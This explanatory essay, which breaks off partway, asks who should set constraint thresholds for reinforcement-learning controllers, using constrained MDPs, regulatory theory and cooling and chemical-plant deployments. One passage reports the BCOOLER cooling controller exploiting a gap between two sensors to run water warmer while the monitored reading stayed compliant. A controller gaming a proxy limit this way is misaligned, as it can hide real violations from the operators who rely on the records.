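# Who should set the constraint thresholds for deployed reinforcement learning controllers

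## What a constraint threshold is, and the ways a rule can set one

A controller is the software or device that reads measurements from equipment and determines what the equipment does next. Examples include a thermostat and the computer that runs a distillation column, a power converter or an office tower's cooling plant. A controller's policy is the rule it uses to turn measurements into actions. Engineers usually write that rule by hand. With reinforcement learning (RL), a developer instead has the controller try actions, in a simulator or on the real equipment, and rewards the results until the controller settles on a policy that earns a lot of reward.

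A cooling controller that earns reward only for saving electricity will learn to switch the cooling off, so someone also gives it limits, such as a maximum room temperature or a maximum pressure. Each of these numbers is a constraint threshold. Three parties could plausibly choose it: the developer, who builds the controller; the operator, who runs the equipment; and the regulator, the public body that makes binding rules for the other two. Deciding which of them should choose is hard, partly because the number means little until someone has also specified what kind of limit it is.

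### A chiller with a limit

A chiller makes the cold water that cools a building's air. Suppose its controller chooses between two actions every hour. Action A runs the chiller gently, which saves 10 dollars of electricity compared with full power and leaves the rooms 4 degrees above their target temperature. Action B runs it harder, which saves 6 dollars and leaves the rooms 1 degree above target. This example ignores the heat that real rooms carry over from one hour to the next. The saving is the reward. The degrees above target are the cost, which here doesn't mean money. The field uses the word for any quantity that somebody wants to hold down.

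The usual mathematical frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states the equipment can be in, the actions open to the controller, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds at least one cost and a limit on it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and write the problem as

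$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where π is the policy, r the reward, c the cost, d the threshold, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. In words: of all the policies whose expected total cost is at most d, find the one with the highest expected total reward.

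Suppose the chiller's limit is an average of 2 degrees, without discounting. If the controller picks A in a share p of the hours and B in the rest, the average is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, degrees, which stays within the limit as long as p is at most one third. The average saving is 6 + 4p dollars an hour, so the best policy picks A one third of the time and saves 7.33 dollars an hour. A controller that had to take the same action every hour could only take B, which saves 6 dollars an hour. Kushwaha and colleagues note that, in general, the best policy may have to choose at random between actions, because only a mixture meets the limit exactly.

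Loosening the limit from 2 degrees to 3 raises the share of A to two thirds and the saving by 1.33 dollars, to 8.67 dollars. The gain per degree of loosening is the limit's shadow price. It is 1.33 dollars anywhere between 1 and 4 degrees. Above 4 degrees it drops to zero, because even a controller that always picks A complies. Below 1 degree there is no shadow price, because no policy complies.

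Training algorithms find the shadow price as a by-product. They commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a multiplier λ times the cost, and train on what remains. When λ is 1.33, both of the chiller's actions score 4.67. A scores higher if λ is any lower, and B if it is any higher. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which alternates between improving the policy against the penalised reward and adjusting λ, raising it if the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it if the cost is below the limit. An hour of A overshoots the chiller's limit by 2 degrees and raises λ two notches, while an hour of B undershoots by 1 degree and lowers it one notch. λ therefore holds steady only with two hours of B for every hour of A, which is the one-third mixture again. *Value constrained model-free continuous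 control* (2019) instead minimises the cost subject to a minimum reward, and there too the multiplier at the end of training is the trade-off between the two.

The shadow price matters to the question of who should choose the threshold because it measures what the party that profits from the equipment stands to gain from each extra degree. The developer can read it off the training run, but a regulator can't know it unless somebody shares it.

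The choice of discount factor, γ, also affects what a threshold means. With γ at 0.99, a steady overshoot of 2 degrees an hour adds up to 200, so the d in the developer's code is 200, a figure no facility manager would recognise. A degree of overshoot a hundred hours from now counts as 0.37 of a degree today. A policy can therefore meet a discounted limit partly by delaying overshoots, and how far it can do so depends on γ, which is normally a setting in the developer's software.

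### Average, every step, or probability

The one-third mixture exactly meets an average limit of 2 degrees, but it leaves the rooms 4 degrees too warm for one hour in three. If the lease sets a limit of "no more than 2 degrees above target", the tenants will probably take that to mean every hour, and on that reading the policy breaks the limit a third of the time. Whoever chooses between an average limit and an hourly one is therefore also deciding how strict the limit is.

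| Form of the limit | For the chiller | Best policy | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean excess of at most 2 degrees | A in one third of hours | 7.33 |
| Every step | Never more than 2 degrees | Always B | 6.00 |
| Probability, by the hour | More than 2 degrees in at most 5% of hours | A in one hour out of twenty | 6.20 |
| Probability, by the day | At most 5% of days with any hour above 2 degrees | A all day, one day in twenty | 6.20 |

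*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, each with its own threshold. They differ in whether they limit the total cost over time or the cost at each step, and in whether the limit must hold in expectation or with certainty. In some, the threshold itself varies, as a speed limit does along a road. Ordinary language can obscure these distinctions. An engineer could honestly describe either a limit on the expected cost at each step or a limit on the actual cost at each step as "a per-step limit of 2". But the one-third mixture, which has an expected cost of exactly 2 in every hour, meets the limit on expected cost and violates the limit on actual cost.

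A limit on probability must specify a time period as well as a number. Over 24 hours, the one-third mixture has a more than 99.9 percent probability of going above 2 degrees at least once. Under the daily limit in the table, once a day contains one bad hour, further bad hours that day don't count against the limit, so the most profitable policy puts them all into one hot day out of twenty. The hourly version spreads the same number of hot hours evenly and saves the same amount, but the people in the building may strongly prefer one pattern to the other.

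Wachi and colleagues add that the limit by the period, which they call a joint chance constraint, is hard to solve directly. Researchers often replace it with a limit on the expected number of violations. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation, so the replacement is safe, but it can be much stricter. With at most 0.05 expected hot hours a day, the chiller may pick A in one hour out of 480, compared with one in twenty under the original daily limit. The saving falls from 6.20 to 6.01, which removes nearly all of the gain over constant B, even though the threshold is still 0.05. A developer who makes this substitution to get a solvable problem has tightened the rule, probably without telling anyone.

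Kushwaha and colleagues list torque on a robot's joints, voltage on a grid and pressure in a chemical plant as quantities where a single excess can do the damage, so the limit has to hold at every step. Training on expected totals doesn't ensure that. Developers who need it usually add something outside the learned policy, such as a safety filter, which is software that checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or changes those it predicts will break a limit. Limits on averages suit quantities whose harm builds up, like wear or resource use. A rule can also limit the worst outcomes, for instance by capping the mean of the worst 5 percent of cases (for the one-third mixture, that mean is 4 degrees). Most of the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues nonetheless assumes expected totals, in part because the theory for them is well developed. That is a fair reason for a researcher, but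 it makes the field's default lenient, so an operator who wants a stricter form has to ask for it.

### One number for several machines

A regulator might still hope to fix the form once and publish a single number for everybody. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ran a small test that bears on this. They trained controllers in six simulated tasks: three in which a simulated body runs or walks, and three navigation tasks, in which a robot reaches a spot (Goal), pushes a box (Push) or presses a button (Button) while it tries to stay out of trouble. In their main navigation experiments each task had its own cost limit, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. Then they imposed 20 on everything. Goal was unaffected, since 20 was its limit already. On the other two navigation tasks the returns (total reward) looked like this:

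| Method | Push, limit 35 | Push, limit 20 | Button, limit 40 | Button, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 4.77 | 1.81 | 8.96 | 2.62 |
| PbCRL | 3.20 | 1.77 | 8.73 | 1.78 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 | 1.90 | 9.01 | 1.97 |
| RLSF | 1.07 | 0.73 | −2.01 | −2.73 |

PPO-Lag is a standard RL algorithm that uses the multiplier method described above, and it had access to the true costs. The other three methods had to infer the constraint from labels and comparisons. Li and colleagues describe the result as a collapse to near zero for all four methods. That slightly overstates it, because RLSF was already failing under the looser limits and could not drop much further. The drop for the three methods besides RLSF is steep, between 45 and 80 percent. Despite its drop, PPO-BT still exceeded the cost limit of 20, with costs of about 28 on Push and 26 on Button.

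Some loss was certain in advance, since a binding limit has a shadow price and tightening it reduces reward. The test gives a sense of how large the loss can be, but its percentages should not be applied to a real plant. It covers one simulation suite, reports no spread between runs for the uniform limit, and was meant to justify limits that vary by task. The mechanism does apply to real plants, where a threshold that has no effect on an easy task can make a hard one close to impossible. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) similarly warns that training with an arbitrarily small threshold may produce a policy that fails at its task.

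A controller can learn its threshold, but someone or something else still sets it. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, observe that existing methods fix the threshold beforehand, while a self-driving car on an unfamiliar road may not know it. Their algorithm estimates the threshold from experience, but it receives a noisy reading of the threshold at every step, so the number already exists in the environment. Li and colleagues learn the limit from judgements about which runs are better and which are safe, so the people who label the runs choose the threshold without ever writing it down. (In the simulated tests, a program that knew the true limit supplied the labels.) Learning the threshold also adds a new source of error. On Button, with a true limit of 40, PPO-BT satisfied the limit it had learned while its real cost was about 51. Its model of the costs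 was roughly symmetric and missed the long tail of very bad runs.

### Four decisions under one name

Setting the limit involves four decisions: which quantity to limit, what form the limit takes, what number to set, and what proof of compliance to require. One party can make all four, but more often they are split between different parties.

Choosing which quantity to limit comes first in practice and gets the least attention. A limit on air temperature at one sensor protects only the air around that sensor. A committee of the US National Academies wrote the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) mainly with pipelines and offshore drilling in mind. The report warns of a streetlight effect, in which regulators limit what they can easily measure even where something else matters more to the harm. It also warns of quantities that leave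 out half of the problem. For example, child-resistant packaging can pass its test and still be too hard for adults to open.

Choosing the number requires some knowledge of how the quantity leads to harm. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) call this link a dose-response relationship, such as the one between emissions and human health. Their *Performance-Based Regulation*, which summarizes a workshop with officials from a dozen US agencies, reports that knowledge of this relationship is sometimes poor. Agencies can instead base the number on the level of risk they think acceptable or on what current technology can achieve, and these approaches can give quite different numbers for the same machine.

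A regulator can also write a rule without a number. The Transportation Research Board contrasts a rule to "avoid unsafe pressures" with a rule to "avoid pressures above X psi". Human inspectors can apply a word like "unsafe", but only up to a point. New Zealand's flexible building standards were so vague that regulators found it hard to ensure performance. A constrained RL algorithm needs a number for the threshold d, so if the rule doesn't give one, either the developer chooses it in the code or the operator chooses it in the settings.

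Rules also differ in how compliance is proved. The evidence can be a measurement from the running equipment or a prediction from a simulation, and either the regulator or the firm may have to produce it. Participants in the 2002 workshop thought performance rules worked well where somebody could measure the result, and worried about cases where nobody could. One of them spoke of "legitimate self-delusion", meaning that firms interpret their own models in the most favorable way. RL adds to this worry because developers often train controllers in a simulator. If the same simulator then supplies the evidence of compliance, any mistake in it will make the policy look better than it is, both in training and in the evidence.

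Splitting the four decisions carelessly can produce a result the regulator didn't intend, as the chiller example shows. Suppose the regulator picks the quantity and the number, 2 degrees, but leaves the form open. If the developer reads the limit as an average, the operator collects 7.33 dollars an hour instead of the 6 the regulator had in mind, even though everyone followed the rule.

### Kinds of rule

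Lawyers and economists have their own terms for how much a rule leaves open. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls "technology-based", applies when the firm acts and dictates the equipment or procedure. A performance standard applies to the output and leaves the means to the firm. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to look for its own hazards, set its own controls and usually show that it follows them.

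US food safety rules are a clear example of management-based rules that let the firm set the threshold. A meat plant must list the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, and set a critical limit for each point. It must then monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. The regulations offer examples of hazards and responses, but the plant chooses the numbers and doesn't need advance approval. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and later find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated food leaves the plant. Other management-based rules require less. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less of them but does not require them to carry it out.

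The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the 2018 study, replaces the three labels with a grid. One axis separates means from ends. The other separates rules aimed at a single contributor to the problem (micro) from rules aimed at the problem as a whole (macro). With a controller in each cell it looks like this:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Pass every action the controller proposes through a safety filter. Usual label: prescriptive | Keep the refrigerant below a stated pressure. Usual label: performance-based |
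| Macro | Analyse what the controller could do wrong, set limits against it, review them every year. Usual label: management-based | Run the plant so that the controller injures nobody, or pay for it. Usual label: general duty or liability |

Each cell has a typical weakness. Inspectors can quickly check for a safety filter, but the rule still requires that filter after something better is available. The pressure limit lets the developer find a cheaper way to comply, but it works only if somebody can measure the pressure, and firms can be tempted to pass the test without serving its purpose, as some makers of diesel cars did. The yearly analysis is useful only to the extent that the regulator can judge it, and small firms may have to hire people to write it. Liability targets the harm directly but applies only after the harm has happened, and a firm that expects no accident, or expects bankruptcy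 to cap its losses, may change little beforehand.

People call the same numerical limit both prescriptive and performance-based, and both labels are partly right. The developer sees the pressure limit as an end, because any policy that stays under it is acceptable. The operator, whose aim is a plant that hurts nobody, sees it as one particular means to that aim, chosen by someone else. Coglianese and colleagues make this point about a rule on how well a single pump must perform, which is formally a performance standard but may leave a firm hardly any discretion. They suggest thinking of a spectrum from pure design rules to pure performance rules.

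The tightness of a limit also affects where a rule falls on that spectrum. If only one technology can meet a limit, the Transportation Research Board notes, the limit has the same outcome as an order to use that technology. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, repeated the point to advisers of the US pipeline regulator. In the chiller example, an average limit of 1 degree leaves constant B as the only policy, so "at most 1 degree" and "always run B" are the same rule. A limit of 2 degrees gives the developer real choices. The term "performance-based" is also used inconsistently, since the US pipeline agency has applied it to requirements that the National Academies would call management-based. When somebody calls a limit on a controller performance-based, it is therefore useful to ask which of the four decisions the limit leaves open.

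### When each kind of rule fits

Coglianese and Lazer also offer conditions for choosing between the three types. They assume that firms generally know better than the government how to reduce a harm but lack sufficient motive to do it. The choice then depends on how alike the regulated firms are and how easily the regulator can measure the results. Where firms run similar operations with stable technology, a regulator can work out one good method and prescribe it. Where the regulator can easily measure results, or something closely correlated with them, a performance standard will work and will usually cost less, since each firm finds its own way to meet it. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, neither option works, and the case for management-based rules is strongest. Even then, they add, the benefit is only potential, because a firm may write a good plan and ignore it. Coglianese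 and Crum have since proposed management-based rules for AI.

This is theory, qualified more than once with "all other things being equal," and the evidence behind it is thin. Participants at the 2002 workshop complained of a lack of studies measuring how well performance standards work, and the Transportation Research Board found in 2018 that claims for and against each type of rule were still too often anecdotal.

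For controllers, the measurement condition applies separately to the variable being limited and to the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Logging a temperature or a voltage costs almost nothing, so a limit on such a variable is a natural performance standard. But the harm may be an explosion that happens once in decades, and a regulator can't measure a change in the rate of such explosions from a few years of records. Even a perfect pressure log is useful for judging the risk of an explosion only to the extent that the person who set the limit understood how pressure affects that risk.

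The other condition is likeness, by which Coglianese and Lazer mean likeness over time as well as across firms. A thousand chillers of one model are very uniform if they all run a frozen policy, which does not change after release. With online learning, the policy keeps changing in use, so each chiller adapts to its own building, and within a year the regulator may face a thousand different controllers under one model number.

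## Building cooling: limits written by facility managers

Engineers at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, put a reinforcement learning controller in charge of the chiller plants at two working sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, including what went badly. The facility managers supplied the limits, with help from Trane and the developers. Writing the limits down was slow, and a setting in the developers' software then shifted some of them.

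### Two trials on working plants

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both already had a conventional controller, a set of hand-written rules that engineers call the sequence of operations. These rules turn machines on and off and choose setpoints, which are target values for simpler control loops (a water temperature of 44°F, for example). The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over choosing the setpoints. Every five minutes it picked 12 values, including the water temperature for each chiller, the pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

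Each trial lasted three months. The two controllers ran on alternate days, so that both had roughly the same weather and weekly pattern of use, and the team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover. It then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the conventional rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional rules beforehand, so a typical plant might have saved more. But both trials fell between the warm and cool seasons. A trial in high summer would probably have saved less, because BCOOLER's advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run close to capacity and the controller has few options.

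BCOOLER learned online, retraining every day on all the data collected so far. It also had to experiment, because the old control rules had so often produced the same actions that the records contained little information about the alternatives. On 5 percent of its steps, about 14 times in a full day, it tried an action that looked promising but uncertain. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, write that developers must negotiate the amount of experimenting with facility managers, who often want the controller to stop exploring and start saving.

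### From 45 degrees to a permitted action

The managers set two kinds of limits. An action limit restricts what the controller may request, such as a chiller setpoint of at most 42°F. An observation limit restricts the sensor readings that follow, such as a water temperature of at most 45°F. Software can guarantee that every request stays within the action limits, but what the equipment does may differ from the request. At Trane's sites, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) also reports mismatches between the actions the controller chose and those the equipment carried out during a month-long trial in a home.

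Nobody can guarantee an observation limit in the same way, because the reading also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building. BCOOLER therefore had to predict it. At each step it did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of setpoints, all within the action limits.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest (or lowest) value that each limited sensor would reach in that time. The ten had the same design and the same data but different random starting points, so their predictions differed somewhat.
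3. It took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions for each limited sensor, and kept the combination only if every sensor passed the test below.
4. From the combinations that were left, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks disagreed about the energy. (On the experimental steps it gave a bonus for disagreement instead.)

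For an upper limit, the test in step 3 is

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where u is the manager's limit and α is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose u is 45°F, and the networks predict a peak of 44.2°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. With α at 1 the left side is 44.7 and the combination passes. With α at 2 it is 45.2 and the combination fails. Adding two more invented candidates shows what that does to the electricity bill:

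| Candidate | Mean predicted peak (°F) | Standard deviation | Power | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water | 44.9 | 0.4 | 285 kW | 44.9, passes | 45.3, fails | 45.7, fails |
| Middle | 44.2 | 0.5 | 300 kW | 44.2, passes | 44.7, passes | 45.2, fails |
| Cool water | 43.6 | 0.3 | 320 kW | 43.6, passes | 43.9, passes | 44.2, passes |

The controller runs the plant at 285, 300 or 320 kW depending on α, while the manager's limit stays at 45 degrees. The predicted peak effectively has to stay below u − ασ, where u is the manager's limit and σ is the standard deviation. When σ is half a degree, each one-unit increase in α lowers the effective limit by half a degree.

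Luo and colleagues set α to 1 and list it in an appendix with technical settings such as the learning rate and the size of the networks, but it partly determines how often the water gets too warm. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an α of 1 would allow actions with up to a 16 percent chance of breaking a given limit, and an α of 2 would allow only those with a chance of about 2 percent or less. The manager's "never above 45" would then become a limit on the probability of exceeding 45, without the manager having seen what that probability was.

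Even those percentages are too precise, because the σ in the formula measures how much ten similar networks disagree, which isn't the same as how wrong they are. If something never happened in their shared data, all ten can agree closely on a wrong prediction about it. The networks were also retrained daily, so σ could change from one day to the next for the same action in the same weather, which would move the effective limit even if nobody changed u or α.

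A positive α makes an upper limit stricter, which can needlessly reduce the building's savings when the manager has already built in a margin. A manager who believes trouble starts at 47°F may write 45°F to be safe, and the developer's margin is then added to the manager's. A developer who wants to report bigger savings can also lower α without changing the manager's list of limits. An operator who wants to control the limit therefore needs a say in α, or at least in how often the controller may break the limit.

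The team considered penalizing violations instead, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. This isn't surprising, since a facility manager would have to say how much relaxing a temperature limit by one degree is worth. BCOOLER looked a fixed 15 minutes ahead rather than discounting the future, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

### Eighty-three limits

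BCOOLER ended up with 59 action limits and 24 observation limits. The developers drew these up with Trane and the facility managers before the live trials. The managers had never needed to state their limits so exactly. They could tell at once whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but it was much harder to list every possible wrong situation in advance as inequalities.

Some of the limits weren't single numbers at all. One capped a temperature at

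$$\min\Big(h_3,\ 3 + \max\big(h_1,\ \min(l_1,\ l_1 + \tfrac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o_1 - l_2))\big)\Big)$$

where the symbols are a mixture of sensor readings and values that the manager had picked and might change. It appears to be a sliding scale: as the reading o₁ goes up, the cap moves along a straight line from one value to another, with 3 added and a ceiling of h₃. An experienced operator may well carry a rule like that around as a habit. Few would write it down in this form without help. The team also found more ordinary errors, such as sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the limits.

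Parts of the list did not work once the controller started to apply it. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action, so BCOOLER handed the plant back to the conventional rule-based controller. The developers then traced the conflict and reviewed it with the facility manager to find out which limits the building needed. They also regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times found the conventional controller taking an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if the list had allowed it. Some observation limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, so the developers and Trane loosened those limits together.

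Most of the fixes loosened the limits, which deserves some suspicion. The limits probably were too tight, since the conventional controller had broken them without anyone reporting harm. But an empty list of actions, or a saving that the controller isn't allowed to make, can only reveal a limit that is too strict. A limit that was missing or too loose would come to light only through the building's own safety checks, or if someone at Trane or DeepMind felt uneasy about a recommendation and switched the controller off. Both companies could do that, though only Trane could switch it back on. The developers also had a stronger motive to look for limits that were too strict, because the trial measured their success in energy saved.

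A missing limit is a realistic worry. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) write that in many cases the operator or product manager doesn't specify the safety constraints and everyone just assumes them. This is an observation from practice, not a survey result, and three of them also worked on BCOOLER, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. They add that violations are likely to be very rare in a system's records, so a developer can't easily recover an unstated limit from old data.

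Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also describe a way for operators to see the effect of a limit before choosing it. The developer trains a policy that takes the limit as an input, then shows the operator how much reward each possible limit would allow. This suits a building where a slightly warmer room is a matter of taste and money. It's less suitable where the harm is rare, because the operator would see precisely how much a looser limit saves but not the damage it could do.

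Choosing which quantities to limit also caused trouble. To keep the problem manageable, the developers required every observation limit to refer to one sensor that the controller's actions could affect. Facility managers therefore couldn't set a limit on occupants' comfort itself, only on stand-ins such as water temperature. Luo and colleagues report that comfort stayed the same, but they base this on BCOOLER having respected the managers' limits.

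One episode shows how a controller can exploit such a stand-in. The 45°F limit applied to a master sensor on the shared supply pipe, but each chiller controlled its output with its own sensor, which at times read 2 degrees higher than the master sensor for the same water. BCOOLER learned from the data that it could then set the chiller to 47°F and keep the master sensor at 45. Luo and colleagues count this among the controller's improvements. It saved energy without exceeding the limit if the chiller's sensor had drifted, but if the master sensor had drifted, the building was getting water 2 degrees over the limit while the records showed full compliance.

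The team counted how often each controller stayed within each observation limit. BCOOLER did so most of the time, at a rate comparable to the conventional rules. That comparison is sensible for an office or a shop, and the managers had accepted that small violations would happen, but it made the old controller's record the working standard rather than the written limits. The system also removed BCOOLER from control automatically if it exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount, so somebody had to choose that amount as well.

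### Who sets the temperature in newer deployments

Unlike BCOOLER, most research on learned controllers for buildings never reaches a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11 percent of the studies had done so. Data centers have become the main exception, although their operators remain wary. The Uptime Institute (2025), which does research for data center operators, gave AI control of data center equipment a trust rating of 35 percent. 01net's *Uptime Institute 16th Annual 2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026) reports that operators in the institute's 2026 survey trusted AI more for lower-risk uses, such as analyzing sensor data and predicting maintenance, than for autonomous control.

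The most detailed recent account, from China, is *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms that hosted a large video-sharing website. It controlled the fans and water valves of the units that blow cold air towards the servers. The researchers set a limit of 25°C for the air in the cold aisles, where the servers draw it in, based on what they call the industry's standard practice. After consulting the engineers on site, they added a second limit on the air leaving each cooling unit.

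The operator's firmest control was over how many units the researchers could run. It allowed them only 4 of the 11 in a room at first, then 6, and finally all of them, as the results came in. This limited the damage a bad policy could have done in the early months, whatever its temperature limit.

The controller treated 25°C as a soft limit and had no filter like BCOOLER's. Its reward included a penalty of ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) for each cold-aisle sensor, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The penalty is 0.13 at 23 degrees, 0.69 at 25 and 2.13 at 27, so it starts before the limit and grows smoothly past it. A weight determines how much this penalty counts against saved electricity. The researchers set the weights by formula so that each part of the reward was of similar size in the historical data, so the way the room had run in the past in effect determined the tradeoff between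 heat and energy.

This appeared to work in the trial. Zhan and colleagues report no violations and a 14 to 21 percent improvement in the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers'. On a small test rig with 22 servers, they multiplied the weight on cold-aisle heat by 5 and by 10, and neither the energy results nor compliance changed much. Two other learning methods on the same rig kept energy use down but let the aisle overheat, so supplying a limit doesn't ensure that a learned policy will obey it. The commercial server rooms were an easier test, because in a two-week comparison the conventional controller also kept the cold aisles below 25°C, and the learned one kept them well below that limit throughout.

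Meta both develops and operates its cooling controller. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a fixed operating range for most of Meta's existing data centers, from 65 to 85°F (about 18 to 30°C) and from 13 to 80 percent relative humidity. The learned controller, trained in a physics-based simulator, sets only the airflow and can't change that range. In a pilot that began in 2021, it cut fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average, and Meta reports that measured temperatures never went out of range. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centers. Because Meta fills both roles, it doesn't have to get limits from a customer, but no outside party has a reason to question the range.

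These energy figures aren't evidence of which way of setting limits works best, because they measure different things. BCOOLER's 9 and 13 percent are for whole chiller plants, Meta's 20 percent is for supply fans only, and Zhan and colleagues' figures are for a ratio between cooling units and servers. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns similarly about the double-digit savings that companies report.

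No regulator chose the temperature limits in these cases. The closest thing to a common rule comes from the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE), whose guidelines are binding only where a law or contract adopts them. ASHRAE recommends inlet air between 18 and 27°C for most data center equipment and allows wider ranges that depend on the class of hardware. The Chinese server rooms' limit of 25°C is stricter than the top of the recommended range, and Meta's limit of 30°C is looser, though the three figures don't all apply to air at the same location. Meta runs its own servers and bears the cost if heat shortens their lives, which may explain some of the difference.

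Research on learned controllers uses ASHRAE's guidance in several ways, only some of them as limits. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), a simulation study, plots a data center's temperatures against ASHRAE's comfort bounds, and the controller incurs no penalty while it stays inside its comfort range. *Deploying reinforcement learning based economizer optimization at scale*, from Amazon, concerns economizers, which cool a building with outside air when the weather allows. Standard practice follows ASHRAE guidelines, with fixed setpoints for each climate region. The learned controller treats those setpoints as a baseline to improve on and replaces them with ones that adapt to the facility.

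The same is true of *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling whose conventional controller follows rules based on ASHRAE's Guideline 36. The benchmark scores how well groups of servers stay between 20 and 40°C. In four tests on larger systems, the conventional controller scored between 68 and 83 percent and the learned controller between 86 and 96 percent. Neither fully complied, so an operator who made that range a strict limit would have had to switch both off.

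Service contracts must also matter, since companies that rent out server space usually promise their customers certain conditions. Meta lists breaches of service requirements among the risks of letting a controller learn on a live system. But Meta doesn't link its temperature range to any contract, and Zhan and colleagues attribute their figure of 25 degrees to industry practice. If either number comes from a contract, the controller's developers have treated that contract as the operator's concern.

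Liquid cooling gives more influence to the hardware manufacturer, which is neither the regulator, the operator nor the developer of the controller. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* promotes a system that cools the company's servers with liquid at 45°C, warm enough for outdoor coolers to shed the heat for much of the year with little mechanical cooling. The manufacturer designed the hardware and knows best what temperature it can stand. An operator can set a lower limit but has little basis for setting a higher one.

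## A chemical plant in Japan: operator limits inside a separate safety system

Cooling controllers could occasionally exceed a temperature limit slightly, because a warm shop or server room rarely hurts anyone, but a chemical plant has less room for error. At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials distills butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Since 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has operated the valves on one of the plant's purification towers. The controller has its own limits, but for dangerous cases the company relies on the alarms and shutdown equipment it already had, which act regardless of what the controller does.

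### Two valves, every fifteen minutes

A distillation tower separates a mixture by boiling point. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so the tower needs close control, and a sudden shower or snowfall can upset it. Control-room staff used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the tower at a steady level. They also tried to use as much waste heat as possible, because steam had to supply the rest of the tower's heat. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, from September 2026, ENEOS chose this tower because conventional automatic control had never fully managed the job, and it kept conventional control where that worked.

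Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, supplied the controller. The plant belonged at the time to JSR, which sold its synthetic rubber business to ENEOS in April 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator of the tower from its design information and trained the controller in it. They then compared the controller's decisions with past operating records, including what it did when problems occurred, and with live data. They also asked veteran staff whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the controller only made recommendations, and staff typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.

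Direct control began on January 17, 2022 and ran for 35 days, or 840 hours. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa's announcement at the time was slightly more cautious, saying that "basically" nobody had to intervene. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee remembers several phone calls from colleagues asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

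ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 percent less steam than staff had used to maintain the liquid level manually, and that it worked even though outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year. The steam figure doesn't show a saving over a good automatic controller or for the plant as a whole.

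Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that by September 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without any problem related to the model. Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of it. The companies were therefore reporting on themselves, and they decided what counted as a problem related to the model.

### Who set which number

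Sakura summed up the design by saying that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The companies describe the barriers but leave out most of the numbers in them.

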